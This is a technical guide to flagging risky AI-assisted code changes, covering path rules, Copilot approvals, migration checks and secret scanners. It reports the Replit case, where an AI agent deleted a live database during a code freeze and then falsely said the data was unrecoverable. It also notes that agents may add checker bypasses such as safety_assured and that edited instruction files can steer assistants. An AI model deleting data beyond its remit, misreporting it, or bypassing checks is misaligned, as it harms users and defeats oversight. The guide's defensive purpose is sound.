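GitHub's required reviewer rule, described earlier, avoids several of these problems. It gives each team its own list of file patterns and a number of approvals, so one team's pattern can't displace another's. GitHub's *Required reviewer rule is now generally available* (2026) gives the example of two reviews from the security team for any change to authentication files. The rule also accepts exclusions. It uses the format of an ignore file, in which a later pattern can bring an excluded file back, whereas in a GitLab section an excluded file stays excluded whatever patterns follow.

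GitHub doesn't intend the required reviewer rule to replace code-owner files, which can name individuals and request reviews without requiring them. The rule is probably the better choice for a High or Critical trigger that only needs a team's approval.

### Push rules and filters

A GitHub push rule that blocks listed paths can have up to 200 entries of up to 200 characters each. That is enough for most lists of folders, but a large company that lists individual files could exceed the limit.

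Until recently, such a rule could not exempt specific paths. A project that wanted to block JAR files (packaged Java programs, which a reviewer can't read) had to either block the one JAR file that a common build tool needs or drop the rule. GitHub's *Push rules in rulesets now support path exceptions* (2026) announces a preview feature that lets a project keep the rule and exempt that file's path.

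GitLab's equivalent is weaker for this purpose. An older edition of GitLab's documentation describes a rule on prohibited file names that applies only to files not yet in the repository. The rule would stop an assistant from adding a new key file but not from editing an existing one. It also uses regular expressions instead of globs. In a regular expression, a star means "repeat the previous character", so a pattern copied from a code-owner file would match the wrong files.

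Continuous integration services also have path filters. In GitHub Actions, GitHub's built-in service, a filter starts a workflow (a scripted series of jobs) only when a changed file matches its pattern. GitHub (2019) added the double star to these filters and a second form that starts the workflow unless every changed file is in a listed folder. The second form is safer for risky code because it also covers new folders.

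Companies mostly use path filters to save computing time, and the filters' limits matter more when a risk grade depends on them. *How does on.paths really work?*, a user's question, quotes GitHub's documentation as saying that a workflow always runs if a push contains more than 1,000 commits or if GitHub takes too long to work out the differences. Those rules err on the safe side, but the filter has also considered only the first 300 changed files. If an assistant adds a hundred files to each of five folders, a workflow that watches one of those folders may never start. The change would then go ungraded, and a missing grade does the most harm when the change is very large.

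The user also reports that workflows ran when no matching file had changed, apparently after developers updated their branch from the main one. GitHub is supposed to compare a changed branch with the point where it last matched the main code, which leaves out other people's edits. A trigger script should make the same comparison, or it will include colleagues' edits when it grades a developer's change.

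The grading workflow should therefore run on every change and match the paths itself. A workflow that never starts records no grade, and the merge gate can't distinguish a change with no risky files from one that was never checked. *Paths Changes Filter*, an add-on for GitHub Actions, makes this fairly easy. It uses path patterns to select which jobs or steps run within a workflow that has already started, which GitHub's built-in path filters can't do.

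### Six groups of sensitive files

Mirage Security's approval gate uses a path list, published in 2026, that covers six groups of files: infrastructure, workflows, tokens, migrations, tenant boundaries and dependencies. A tenant is one of several customers whose data sits in the same system. The patterns below are examples for the web shop, assuming it also hosts shops for other merchants. The last column is a guess for an ordinary web product.

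| Group | Example patterns | What a fault could do | How often it would fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependencies | `package.json`, `package-lock.json` | Bring in a stranger's code | Most often |
| Migrations | `/db/migrations/` | Lose or lock data | Often while the product is growing |
| Infrastructure | `/terraform/`, `Dockerfile` | Expose or delete servers | Sometimes |
| Workflows | `/.github/workflows/` | Leak release keys or switch off tests | Seldom |
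| Tokens | `/auth/tokens/` | Let someone sign in as another person | Seldom |
| Tenant boundaries | `/db/tenant-scope.ts` | Show one merchant another's orders | Rarely |

Dependency files probably change most often, because many different tasks touch them. A new feature may need a package, security fixes arrive every week, and many teams use a program that proposes updates automatically. Migrations are probably next, because new features tend to need new columns and tables. A team that merges each change as a single commit can check this guess by using Git to count the commits from the past three months that touched a given path.

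The order matters because it is nearly the reverse of how much a reviewer gains from a flag. A reviewer is likely to learn something from a rare change to the tenant boundary, but by her fifteenth package update of the month she probably isn't reading closely. If all six groups had a minimum of High, dependency updates could take up most of the code owners' time. A team might give the dependency files Medium and reserve High for the addition of a new package, though detecting that also requires a content trigger.

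Workflow files are on the list because a workflow may be able to read the keys a company uses to publish its product. A workflow also runs the tests and perhaps the risk triggers, and a one-line edit can switch off either.

The token group is the easiest to write badly, because "token" has several meanings. A pattern such as `**/*token*` can also match design files, where a token is a named colour or spacing value, and language-model code, where it is a fragment of text. In a product with a large design system, the pattern would mostly flag design files. The folder where the shop issues and checks sign-in tokens is a better target.

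Tenant boundaries are the hardest group to express as paths. In many products, the boundary is a condition that limits each database query to one customer's records, and a query in any file can omit it. A path trigger can flag changes to the shared code that adds the condition, but it can't detect a new query that bypasses that code. Rewind wrote its own AI reviewers partly for this reason, arguing that a generic security reviewer wouldn't recognize a leak between customers in Rewind's code.

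A borrowed list like this is most useful for checking the team's own search. If the web shop's team had found no files for one of the groups, it should have asked why. If it had only copied the six groups, it would have left out the refund calculation.

### Renamed, generated and shared files

Path triggers assume that a file's location reveals what it does. Several kinds of file break this assumption.

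**Renamed and deleted files.** Suppose an assistant moves `auth/session.ts` to `lib/session.ts` and also changes the session length. Git normally recognises this as a rename, and its shortest listing of changed files gives only the new path. A trigger on the authentication folder wouldn't fire on this change or on any later edit to the file. Checking both the old and new paths against the patterns catches the move. Git's `--no-renames` option makes this easy by listing the move as one deleted file and one added file.

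The listing includes deleted files, but a script that opens each file in the finished version of the code can miss them because they are no longer there. Deletions should fire the same triggers as edits, since deleting a permission check may do more damage than editing one.

**Generated files** are files that a program writes from other files. For example, a program can generate the code that handles messages from a definition of the message format. A small edit to the definition can change thousands of generated lines that reviewers don't want to read. GitLab's documentation suggests exempting automatically updated files from code-owner approval. Its example exempts generated folders, two lock files and `.gitlab-ci.yml`, which configures GitLab's pipelines.

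Exempting pipeline configuration is a strange choice, because GitLab's design for risk grading gives it a minimum of High. A team that copied the example would remove the code owner's approval from a file that the design treats as sensitive. Exempting generated folders is more reasonable, but an assistant can still edit a generated file directly. The exemption is safe if the continuous integration service regenerates the files and rejects the change when the result differs. The trigger then belongs on the definition from which the files are generated.

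A lock file records the exact version of every package a product uses, including packages that other packages need. It is long and dull, but a change to it can replace code that runs in the product. A path trigger can detect that the lock file changed but not which package did.

One useful signal is a lock file that changes when the list of requested packages doesn't. This is sometimes a routine update within the permitted versions, so it doesn't warrant a High rating by itself, but a reviewer should ask what the assistant was doing. Copilot's code review excludes dependency files such as `package.json` and `Gemfile.lock`, as well as log files and SVG images, so a team that relies on it for routine changes needs another tool or a person to review these files.

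The refund calculation might use a shared helper in `lib/money.ts` that rounds amounts to the nearest cent. An error there affects every refund, but the team might not think of the file because it is outside the billing folder. The search through imports should find it, and the team can then list it by name.

Following imports automatically is more thorough but marks too many files as Critical. The refund calculation uses the logging code, for example, so the logging code would become Critical even though nearly every file in the product imports it. A reasonable compromise is to have a script list the files that the most sensitive code imports directly, and let a person choose among them. If only the billing code uses the rounding function, moving that function into the billing folder is better still, because the existing pattern then covers it.

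### Files that steer the assistant

Many repositories now contain instructions for AI assistants, written in ordinary language. GitHub's list of the ones that Copilot's code review reads includes `AGENTS.md`, `CLAUDE.md`, `GEMINI.md`, `REVIEW.md`, `.github/copilot-instructions.md`, and the folders `.github/instructions` and `.github/skills`. An edit to one of these files can influence every change an assistant later writes or reviews, even though it doesn't alter the product itself. A sentence telling assistants to skip permission checks in internal tools could do more damage than a single faulty check.

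Most of these files use `.md`, the usual extension for documentation. If the web shop's safe list includes `*.md` so that corrections to help pages can stay Low, it also covers the instruction files. A separate trigger with a minimum of High solves this under the maximum rule. Its patterns should be unanchored, because some assistants also read instruction files in subfolders.

When Copilot reviews a change, it reads its instructions from the branch that contains the change, not from the base branch. GitHub presents this as a convenience because developers can try out new instructions before merging them. But it also means that a developer can edit the instructions used to review their own change. GitHub reads code-owner files from the base branch, which is clearly better for a control on risky changes.

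Copilot's code review used to read only the first 4,000 characters of instruction files in the `.github` folder, but GitHub (2026) removed the limit in June. A line at the bottom of a long file now counts as much as one at the top, and a human reviewer is less likely to scroll down to it.

### Copilot approvals by path

These details became more important on 1 September 2026, when GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced a public preview in which Copilot's approval can count towards the number a change needs before merging. Every Copilot review now includes an assessment of whether the change is ready to approve, but the assessment alone does not affect merging. Copilot's approvals do not count by default. Administrators can control this for an enterprise, an organisation or a single repository, and a repository's administrators can choose which file paths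 Copilot may approve.

For Copilot, then, the path list has become a list of permissions, much like the safe list described earlier. The web shop could start with its help pages and translations. But if it wrote the help pages as `*.md`, the pattern would also match Copilot's own instructions, and Copilot could approve a change to them after reading the new version.

GitHub's announcement doesn't cover changes that touch both a permitted path and another one. Every file should have to match, as with the safe list. A team can check whether GitHub requires this by submitting a harmless change that edits one file of each kind. The announcement also doesn't specify whether Copilot can approve a change that includes a file type it doesn't review. Until that is clear, dependency files should stay off the permitted list. Administrators have been able to hide paths from Copilot's review since June,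 and those paths should stay off the list too.

Copilot may also approve its own work. According to GitHub (2026), Copilot has been able to automatically review changes written by bots since late August, including those by Copilot's cloud agent, which writes code on GitHub's servers. Neither announcement rules out Copilot approving these changes. The agent and the reviewer may well run on similar models and miss the same faults, so a team should check how its settings handle such changes before counting the approval as independent.

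GitHub's design treats new commits more strictly than GitLab's plan for risk grades does. If somebody pushes commits after Copilot has approved a change, GitHub dismisses the approval, and a developer has to request a new review to get another. So nobody can get approval for an edit to a help page and then add an edit to the refund code under the same approval.

GitHub still advises teams to supplement Copilot's feedback with a human review, even though this feature lets Copilot's approval replace a colleague's. The announcement gives no figures on how often Copilot approves faulty changes. A team that wants to try the feature should keep a required reviewer rule on its High and Critical paths. Changes there will then still need a named team's approval, so a mistake in the list of permitted paths shouldn't by itself let a change to the refund calculation through.

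## Writing triggers for destructive database changes

A path trigger on the web shop's migrations folder gives the same risk level to a migration that adds an empty column and one that deletes the customer table. To distinguish them, a trigger has to check the statements in the file. Most migrations contain SQL, the language programs use to give instructions to a database, and only a few SQL commands can delete data. But a keyword search for those commands flags a lot of harmless code and misses migrations that contain no SQL.

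### What can go wrong

`DROP TABLE` deletes a table and its data, while `TRUNCATE` deletes all the rows but keeps the table. `DELETE` and `UPDATE` normally have a `WHERE` clause that selects rows, and without it they apply to every row. Dropping a column deletes that column's value from every row.

Narrowing a column, which means changing it to a type that can hold less, is easier to overlook. If an assistant changes the refund amount from a decimal to a whole number, PostgreSQL, a widely used database, rounds every stored amount without reporting an error.

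**Long locks.** A database may lock a table while altering it, which makes other queries wait. Ecosyste.ms' *Strong Migrations*, a copy of the documentation for a migration checker, explains that changing a column's type usually makes PostgreSQL rewrite the whole table, and that nobody can read or write to the table until the rewrite finishes. With a few hundred rows, the rewrite finishes before anyone notices, but on the web shop's orders table it could stop the checkout.

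**Lost compatibility.** The old version of an application often keeps running for a while after a migration, and its queries fail if they use a column that the migration renamed or dropped. Atlas' *Lint*, a release note for another migration checker, notes that this happens even when the column is empty. The SQL alone doesn't show whether a statement will cause an outage, because that depends on whether any running version still uses the column.

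The web shop might set these minimum levels:

| Harm | Operations | Can the team undo it? | Minimum level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data loss | `DROP TABLE`, `TRUNCATE`, `DELETE` or `UPDATE` without `WHERE`, dropped or narrowed column | Only from a backup | High, or Critical for records nobody could recreate |
| Long lock | Changed column type, ordinary index, new constraint on existing rows | Yes, by cancelling the statement | Medium, or High for the largest tables |
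| Lost compatibility | Renamed table or column | Usually, by renaming it back | Medium |

Orders and refunds would be Critical. Sessions would be High, because customers who lose theirs can sign in again.

These distinctions only matter if the migrations folder has a low minimum. GitLab's design gives all migrations at least High, so under the maximum rule a Medium trigger would change nothing. If the folder stays at the default of Medium, Medium triggers still don't change the level, but they supply a reason and select the right checklist question. For a dropped or renamed column, the question is whether the release that stopped using the old name has reached every server.

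Unblocked replaced the rule that had flagged a harmless new column with one that covers some cases of each harm. The new rule applies to dropped or renamed tables and columns, changed column types, and new required columns without a default value. It doesn't cover deleted rows, so a migration that empties the orders table with `DELETE` would not match it.

### One trigger in three versions

The six snippets below are invented, but each represents a common case. The snippet that deletes sessions is the maintenance script from the first example. `remove_column` belongs to Ruby on Rails, a web application framework that we assume the shop uses for its stockroom system.

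| Snippet | File | Needs extra review? |
|---|---|---|
| `ALTER TABLE customers DROP COLUMN phone;` | `db/migrations/041_phone.sql` | Yes |
| `DELETE FROM sessions;` | `scripts/clear_sessions.sql` | Yes |
| `remove_column :products, :supplier` | `db/migrate/017_supplier.rb` | Yes |
| `DROP TABLE gift_cards;` (undoes the creation of that table) | `db/migrations/042_gift_cards.sql` | No |
| `-- Do not drop table orders, refunds need it` | `db/migrations/043_refunds.sql` | No |
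| `DROP TABLE IF EXISTS orders;` (resets a test database) | `tests/fixtures/reset.sql` | No |

The simplest trigger is a bare keyword, such as a search for "drop" in every edited line. It catches the dropped column, but it also fires on all three harmless snippets. In a real project it would fire on drop-down menus and on documentation that explains how to restore a database. Adding "delete" would catch the session deletion, but it would also fire on the code for every delete button in the product.

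**A regular expression.** The next version searches only the added lines of files in the two migration folders:

```
(?i)\b(drop\s+(table|column)|truncate|delete\s+from)\b
```

The opening `(?i)` ignores capitals, `\s+` allows any amount of space, and `\b` marks the edge of a word. The test file no longer matters because it is in another folder. The comment and the rollback code still match. The search no longer covers the session deletion, because a maintenance script isn't a migration. The expression also misses `ALTER TABLE customers DROP phone`, which does the same damage, because PostgreSQL lets developers leave out the word "column".

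The expression flags every `DELETE`, including those with a `WHERE` clause. Atlas' *Migration Analyzers* gives an example of a narrower rule, which permits statements matching `DELETE .+ WHERE` and rejects any other `DELETE`. However, in most regular expressions a dot doesn't match a line break, and developers often put `WHERE` on a new line. Unless the tool joins the lines first, the rule would reject these deletions even though they have a `WHERE` clause.

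A worse problem is that the trigger never searches removed lines. If an assistant deletes only the line that contains the `WHERE` clause, the trigger has nothing to search.

After a parser splits the file into SQL statements, a rule can check whether any of them drops a table or column, or is a `DELETE` with no condition, however the developer laid out the text. The parser ignores comments and recognizes a dropped column with or without the word "column".

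The rule should parse the whole file as it was before the change and as it would be afterwards, and report the dangerous statements that are new. It then catches the removed `WHERE` clause. Because it makes fewer mistakes, the shop can also run it on all SQL files outside the test folder, including maintenance scripts. If the rule also skips rollback code, the results are as follows:

| Snippet | Keyword | Regular expression | Parsed SQL |
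|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped column | Hit | Hit | Hit |
| Session deletion | Miss | Miss | Hit |
| Rails method | Miss | Miss | Miss |
| Rollback code | False positive | False positive | Correct pass |
| Comment | False positive | False positive | Correct pass |
| Test file | False positive | Correct pass | Correct pass |
| **Total** | 1 hit, 3 false positives, 2 misses | 1 hit, 2 false positives, 2 misses | 2 hits, no false positives, 1 miss |

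The totals don't predict how the triggers would do on real changes, because the snippets are there to show particular mistakes.

Parsing also has limits. A statement that changes a column's type gives only the new type, so a rule can't tell whether the change narrows or widens the column without the table's old definition. The simplest rule flags every type change. A `WHERE` clause may also select every row, as `WHERE true` does. Locks are even harder to assess because they can depend on the database version. According to Atlas, adding a column in the middle of a table is instant in MySQL 8.0.29 and later, but some earlier versions rebuild the whole table.

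A SQL parser also can't help with SQL inside text strings, which often appear in application code and in some migrations that build statements at run time. The regular expression can still match "DROP COLUMN" inside a string, so it is worth keeping for program code outside the test folder and using the parser for SQL files.

### Rollback code

A migration that creates a table normally also contains rollback code that drops it. A text trigger for `DROP TABLE` therefore fires on nearly every migration that creates a table, although this is among the safest changes a migration can make. Triggers for dropped columns have the same problem. One of the recommended examples on Ecosyste.ms adds a column in its forward code and removes it in its rollback code.

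Some migration tools put the rollback in a separate file, which a rule can skip with just a path pattern. Others put the forward migration and the rollback in one SQL file, separated by a marker comment. A parser ignores comments, so the trigger script has to split the file at the marker before parsing it. pkg.go.dev's *lint* (2026) describes a small checker that parses only the forward migration, and strong_migrations, the Rails checker documented on Ecosyste.ms, turns off its checks for rollbacks by default.

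Rollback code can still delete valuable data. If the shop sells gift cards for a month and somebody then rolls the migration back, the `DROP TABLE` deletes the customers' balances. A reviewer can't judge that danger before the table exists, so it makes more sense to require approval when somebody starts a rollback on the live database.

An assistant could also edit the rollback half of an old migration. The safest exemption therefore skips a drop in a rollback only if it undoes something the same file creates.

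The opposite mistake is to assume rollback code will undo the damage. Rolling back a migration that dropped a table recreates the table without its data.

Some drops in the forward half are harmless too. SQLite, a small database program, can't make certain changes to a column directly. Atlas shows the usual workaround: the migration creates a new table, copies the rows into it, drops the old table and gives the new one the old name. This loses no data if the copy is complete. A minimum of High is still reasonable, because a column left out of the copying statement disappears even though no statement in the file explicitly drops it.

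### Migrations that contain no SQL

All three versions of the trigger missed `remove_column :products, :supplier`, which deletes a column and its data. In many projects, developers usually call a framework's methods instead of writing SQL for migrations, and the framework generates the SQL when the migration runs.

Adding `remove_column` to the regular expression helps, but frameworks have many other methods that delete data, and some may do so only with certain options. In Rails, for example, `create_table` with `force: true` can drop an existing table of the same name.

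Some destructive changes don't include a method call, because some tools let developers describe the database structure they want and then work out the migration. In an example from Atlas' *Destructive Change Policy*, a developer deletes the line for a column called `legacy_email` from such a description, and Atlas generates a `DROP COLUMN` statement. If the team commits the generated migration with the change, the parser can catch the statement there. But if the tool generates the migration only during deployment, the diff contains only a removed line with a column name.

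The answer is to examine what the migration will do, and the available checkers go about this differently:

| Checker | What it examines | Rails `remove_column` | `DROP TABLE` written in SQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squawk | Parsed PostgreSQL files | Not covered | Reports it |
| strong_migrations | Rails method calls, as the migration runs | Stops it | Stops all raw SQL, without inspecting it |
| Atlas | SQL migrations, simulated on a temporary database | Only if another tool writes out the SQL | Reports it |

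Docs.rs' *squawk* describes a checker that can post its warnings as comments on a GitHub pull request. The checker suits teams that write their own SQL. Teams can also pass a framework's migrations to a SQL checker if the framework can print them as SQL, as Django does with its `sqlmigrate` command.

strong_migrations works inside Rails. When a developer runs a migration that calls a risky method, the checker stops it with an error and suggests a safer way. To go ahead anyway, the developer wraps the call in a block named `safety_assured`.

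The definition of danger in strong_migrations differs from the one a risk list needs. According to Ecosyste.ms, the tool treats an operation as dangerous if it blocks reads or writes for more than a few seconds or is likely to cause application errors. It stops `remove_column` because Rails caches the old columns until the application restarts, not because data is lost. It has no check for dropping a table, so a team that relies on it should add a custom check for `drop_table`, which the tool allows. It also doesn't detect dangerous bulk updates of existing rows.

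Other frameworks have similar tools. For Laravel, the Packagist package *laravel-strong-migrations* parses the migration's PHP code, so it doesn't have to run the migration. For Django, *django-safe-migrations* warns developers when they generate a migration and can also block unsafe migrations from running.

Atlas' *Verifying Migration Safety* describes running its checks in continuous integration, which now requires a paid plan. By default the check fails for dropped tables and columns and only reports most other problems. Two of its features would help with false positives:

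- A migration can include a test that stops it if the table or column it is about to drop still contains data. The reviewer then doesn't have to guess.
- A team can exempt tables and columns whose names start with `drop_`. It first renames the table in a separate change, and any code that still needs it fails while the data still exists. Dropping it some weeks later is then much safer.

The rename has to be in an earlier migration, or an assistant could rename a table and drop it in the same change.

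Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, describes how Prisma 8, a database tool, labels each operation in a migration as additive, widening, data or destructive, in a form other programs can read. A risk trigger could use these labels and wouldn't need any patterns. The post advertises Prisma's own product and gives no figures on how often the labels are right.

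The markers that override these checkers are also very good trigger keywords for the web shop. In a Rails migration, `safety_assured` normally appears because somebody has decided to override a warning. A text trigger on that word would flag both removed columns and raw SQL, without a list of methods. The equivalent comments in Squawk and Atlas, `squawk-ignore` and `atlas:nolint`, deserve the same trigger. An assistant may well add these overrides unprompted, since the strong_migrations error message mentions `safety_assured`, and Madden argues that agents tend to use whatever bypass an error message mentions.

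### The Replit deletion

The best-known case of an AI agent deleting a database didn't involve a code change. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an app with an agent from Replit, whose service writes and hosts apps. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted the live database during a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to change anything. The database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. SaaStr's own account mentions eleven warnings to the agent in capital letters.

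The agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data. That was false, and he recovered it. (The AI-generated summary in OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) mentions permanent data loss, which doesn't fit the other accounts.)

heise's *Artificial intelligence* cites screenshots in which the agent gives the command as `npm run db:push`. A script with that name usually makes a database match the structure described in the code, and Madden warns that such commands can delete any data that no longer fits. The agent's output isn't a log, and it was wrong about the backup, so the exact command is less certain than the deletion.

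Risk triggers on code changes would not have stopped this, because the command acted on the live database as soon as the agent ran it. Nobody had proposed a change for merging, so a merge gate would have had nothing to grade. The underlying fault was that Replit used one database for preview, testing and production, and the agent could write to it.

Replit has since changed this. According to Replit's *Development and production databases*, the agent can alter a development database but can only read the production one. When the user publishes the app, Replit flags any structural changes that could remove data, waits for approval, and then applies the changes to production. Database permissions now prevent the agent from deleting live data directly, and a review covers deletions that come with a new version. A risk trigger can help with the review but can't replace the permissions.

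The right control depends on how a destructive statement reaches the live database:

| Route to the live database | Main control |
|---|---|
| A migration that runs after merging | Risk trigger at the merge gate |
| A maintenance script that somebody runs later | Risk trigger, plus limits on who can run it |
| A rollback of an earlier migration | Approval when somebody starts it |
| A command the assistant runs itself | Database permissions |

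An alternative is to have a person approve each command before the assistant runs it, but the evidence for this is discouraging. @IT, a Japanese trade publication, reports an experiment by Anthropic with 1,053 testers, in which an obviously dangerous command replaced one of the confirmation requests in a Claude Code session. Only 13.6% of the testers stopped it. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more requests. An automatic classifier blocked 89%. Anthropic sells the classifier as part of Claude Code, so an independent test would be useful, but even by these figures about one dangerous command in nine would get through.

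Permissions can block a destructive change even if nobody notices it. The web shop should give its assistant an account that can't write to the live database, and make sure that no file the assistant can read contains a password for a more powerful account. It can test the assistant's permissions by using its account to try to create an empty table in the live database. If the attempt succeeds, fixing the permissions is more urgent than improving the triggers.

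## Writing triggers for embedded secrets

An assistant that needs a password to finish a task may write it into the code. Suppose the web shop asks for a script that retries failed refunds. The script has to sign in to the payment provider and the live database, so the assistant copies both credentials into it. The script works, but everyone who can read the repository can now send refunds from the shop's account.

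Secrets are credentials such as passwords, private keys, and the API keys and tokens that programs use to identify themselves to each other. A secret can appear in any file, so path triggers are little help. Secret scanners, such as the open-source Gitleaks and TruffleHog, are collections of content triggers for finding secrets. They look for known formats, random-looking strings and telltale words nearby, and some also test whether a credential works.

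### Known formats

Many issuers start their keys with a fixed prefix. Stripe's live secret keys begin with `sk_live_`, for example, and many of Amazon's access keys begin with `AKIA`. A regular expression can check the prefix, the length and the permitted characters. The check takes almost no time, and the flag can include the issuer's name, so the reviewer knows where to cancel the key. The main drawback is that somebody has to write a pattern for every issuer and revise it when a format changes.

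Such a pattern misses passwords that people make up, and it accepts dummy keys with the right shape. *A Comparative Study of Software Secrets Reporting by Secret Detection Tools* (Basak, Cox and colleagues, 2023) describes a pattern that matched `sk_live_` followed by a row of ones. Some issuers guard against such false matches with a checksum, a few characters that they calculate from the rest of the key. The scanner repeats the calculation and rejects the key if the result differs, so an invented key almost never passes.

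Patterns can also miss real keys because of the text around them. Mishra (2026), in *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection*, generated credentials from a scanner's own patterns and placed them in twelve different contexts. Five of the 24 rules tested often failed when the credential ended in a hyphen. These rules ended in `\b`, which matches only at the edge of a word, and there is no such edge between a hyphen and a quotation mark. If the characters in a key are random, about one SendGrid key in 64 ends in a hyphen, and the scanner reported nothing for those keys.

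For six of the nine credential types it detected, Gitleaks missed any credential followed by a comma, a closing bracket or an ampersand. It therefore found an Amazon key in an assignment but not the same key passed directly to a function.

Mishra repaired the hyphen fault by replacing the final `\b` with `(?![A-Za-z0-9_])`, which requires only that no letter, digit or underscore follows. An earlier attempt looked just as reasonable but broke two rules in another situation. A team that writes its own patterns should test each one on a key in quotes, in a function call and in a web address, and repeat the tests after every edit.

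### Randomness

Issuers generate keys at random, so a scanner can look for strings that seem random. The usual measure is Shannon entropy:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the fraction of the string's characters that are a given symbol, and the sum covers each distinct symbol in the string. The result is in bits per character.

In a 32-character hexadecimal string that uses all 16 symbols equally, each symbol appears twice, so p is 2/32, or 1/16, and log₂ p is −4. Each symbol contributes 1/16 × 4 = 0.25, so the entropy is 16 × 0.25 = 4.0 bits per character.

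In "password", the letter s appears twice and the other six letters appear once each. The s contributes 2/8 × 2 = 0.5 and each of the others contributes 1/8 × 3 = 0.375, for a total of 2.75.

A trigger with a threshold of 3.5 would fire on the hexadecimal string but not on "password". The hexadecimal string could be a key, but it could equally be a file hash, a fingerprint calculated from a file's contents. (Real hashes of this length mostly score around 3.7 because their symbols don't appear equally often.) Git's commit identifiers look much the same. In 2024 the GitHub user m417z reported in *Push protection false positive, push declined (and it's not even enabled)* that GitHub had blocked a push because of a file that contained hashes.

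The rule misses weak passwords chosen by people, and lowering the threshold doesn't solve this. "Password" and "checkout" both score 2.75, so a threshold low enough to catch the first would also fire throughout a web shop's code. Length also limits the score, because a string of n characters can't score above log₂ n. Even a perfectly random eight-character password can't exceed 3.0, and a string needs at least twelve characters to reach 3.5.

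The formula also ignores the order of the characters, so the alphabet from a to z scores 4.7. Basak and colleagues compare the dummy value `ThisIsAReallyLongString` with a random-looking token. They report a slightly higher score for the dummy, but the formula gives it 4.09 and the token 4.12. Either way, no threshold usefully separates the two.

Entropy is quick to compute, but reviewers have to spend time on the flags it produces. It is more useful as a second condition. For example, a known-format rule could also require a minimum entropy so that it doesn't flag the key made of ones.

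### Nearby words

A third type of trigger looks for a name such as `password`, `token` or `secret` next to a value. It takes as little compute as the others, and it can catch `db_password = "summer2024"`, whose value has an entropy of only 2.9 bits per character and no known format.

The errors come from treating a keyword as proof of a secret. Basak and colleagues found a password pattern that matched `pwd`, the command that prints the current folder. TruffleHog looked for the word "gitlab" within 40 characters of a possible token, so it reported part of a documentation address, `add-a-file-using-the-`, as a GitLab token. Another scanner matched only names ending in "key" or "token", so it missed secrets with the word elsewhere in their names.

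The trigger should fire only when the secret's value is in the code itself. A line that reads a password from a server setting also contains the word "password", but that is the recommended way to handle passwords. A parser can distinguish a text string from a call that fetches a setting.

Secrets in ordinary sentences are harder to catch. Agent skills are packages of instructions and code for AI assistants, and one might contain a sentence telling the assistant which password to use. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) lists natural-language instructions and printed output among the channels that existing detectors do not cover. The web shop should therefore scan its instruction files too.

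### Live tests

A scanner can also test a credential by using it to send the issuer a harmless request, such as one for the account's name. If the issuer accepts the request, the credential works, so this check leaves few false positives. Most of those are keys that the issuer expects to be public, such as some that web pages send to every visitor's browser.

The test is the hardest of the four methods to set up. Somebody has to write a safe request for each issuer, and the scanner needs network access, which Mishra's test environment lacked. The test also sends the secret over the network, so the request must go only to the genuine issuer.

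A failed test is weaker evidence than a successful one. The web shop's database probably accepts connections only from the shop's own servers, so a scanner elsewhere can't try the password. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) claims that teams miss 46% of critical secrets if they prioritise only those they can validate. The figure comes from a company that sells secret scanning, but a secret can indeed work even if a scanner can't validate it. A scanner should drop a flag only when the issuer definitely rejects the key, not when the test gets no answer.

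The table shows the results of the four methods on the refund script and two harmless strings. The names next to the values are `payment_key`, `db_password`, `checksum` and, for the dummy, `payment_key` again.

| Text | Known format | Entropy above 3.5 | Nearby word | Live test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real payment key | Hit | Hit | Hit | Hit |
| Database password `summer2024` | Miss | Miss | Hit | Hit only if the scanner can reach the database |
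| File hash | Correct pass | False positive | Correct pass | Correct pass |
| Dummy key made of ones | False positive | Correct pass | False positive | Correct pass |

### Comparisons of scanners

The most cited comparison of secret scanners is now mainly of historical interest. Basak and colleagues ran nine scanners on 818 public repositories with 15,084 hand-labelled secrets. No scanner had both high precision and high recall, and five had precision below 7%.

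Two later tests used different material. *Argus* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested how well other tools could separate real secrets from false alarms among 97 TruffleHog detections, slightly more than half of which were real. *Secrets That Survive Everything* (2026) tested nine scanners on 194 credentials in running web applications.

| Test | Scanner | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
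| Basak and colleagues | GitHub | 75% | 36% |
| | Gitleaks | 46% | 88% |
| | TruffleHog | 6% | 52% |
| | SpectralOps | Under 1% | 67% |
| Wang and colleagues | Gitleaks | 79% | 46% |
| | SpectralOps | 71% | 79% |
| | GPT-4o | 72% | 93% |
| | Argus | 96% | 95% |
| *Secrets That Survive Everything* | TruffleHog | 90% | 37% |
| | SecretSifter | 86% | 78% |

Recall figures for the 2023 test include a secret if the scanner reported it anywhere in the repository. GitHub's recall fell to 3% when the scanner had to report every copy in the right place.

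TruffleHog's precision varied widely between tests, from 6% in one to 90% in another. When Wang and colleagues checked 2,000 of its detections from a broad scan of public code, fewer than 3.4% were real secrets. The tests used different versions and settings, but the material being scanned probably matters more. Many of the false detections in the broad scan were commit identifiers and default settings, and a repository's full history contains far more of both than a single change does. These percentages therefore don't predict how a scanner would perform on the web shop's changes.

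Mishra compared three scanners and declined to rank them, because the test covered only ten credential types and each scanner found either every example of a type or none. Their order by false positives also depended on what was scanned, with Mishra's own scanner producing the most on constructed examples and the fewest on real code.

### Language models as a second stage

Argus starts with TruffleHog's detections. Agents running on GPT-4o then check each one's format, the surrounding text and, if necessary, where the project uses it. Argus's own designers tested it on 97 repositories, which cost $2.21 in total to process. Every case in the test came from TruffleHog, so the test can't measure how many secrets Argus would miss because TruffleHog never reported them.

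Rahman, Wahab and colleagues (2025), in *Secret Breach Detection in Source Code with Large Language Models*, also used regular expressions to find candidate secrets and a language model to classify them. GPT-4o, given a few examples, reached 93% precision and 95% recall. But half of the test candidates were real secrets, compared with about 15% in the collection they came from. If 15% of the test candidates had been real, the same error rates would have given a precision of roughly 70%.

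A much smaller model that the researchers trained for the task did better, finding 1,463 of 1,500 secrets with only four false positives. It took about a fifth of a second per candidate on one graphics card. Its accuracy may be overstated, because fewer than a third of the secrets in the collection are distinct. Unless the researchers removed duplicates, copies of the same secret probably appeared in both the training and test data.

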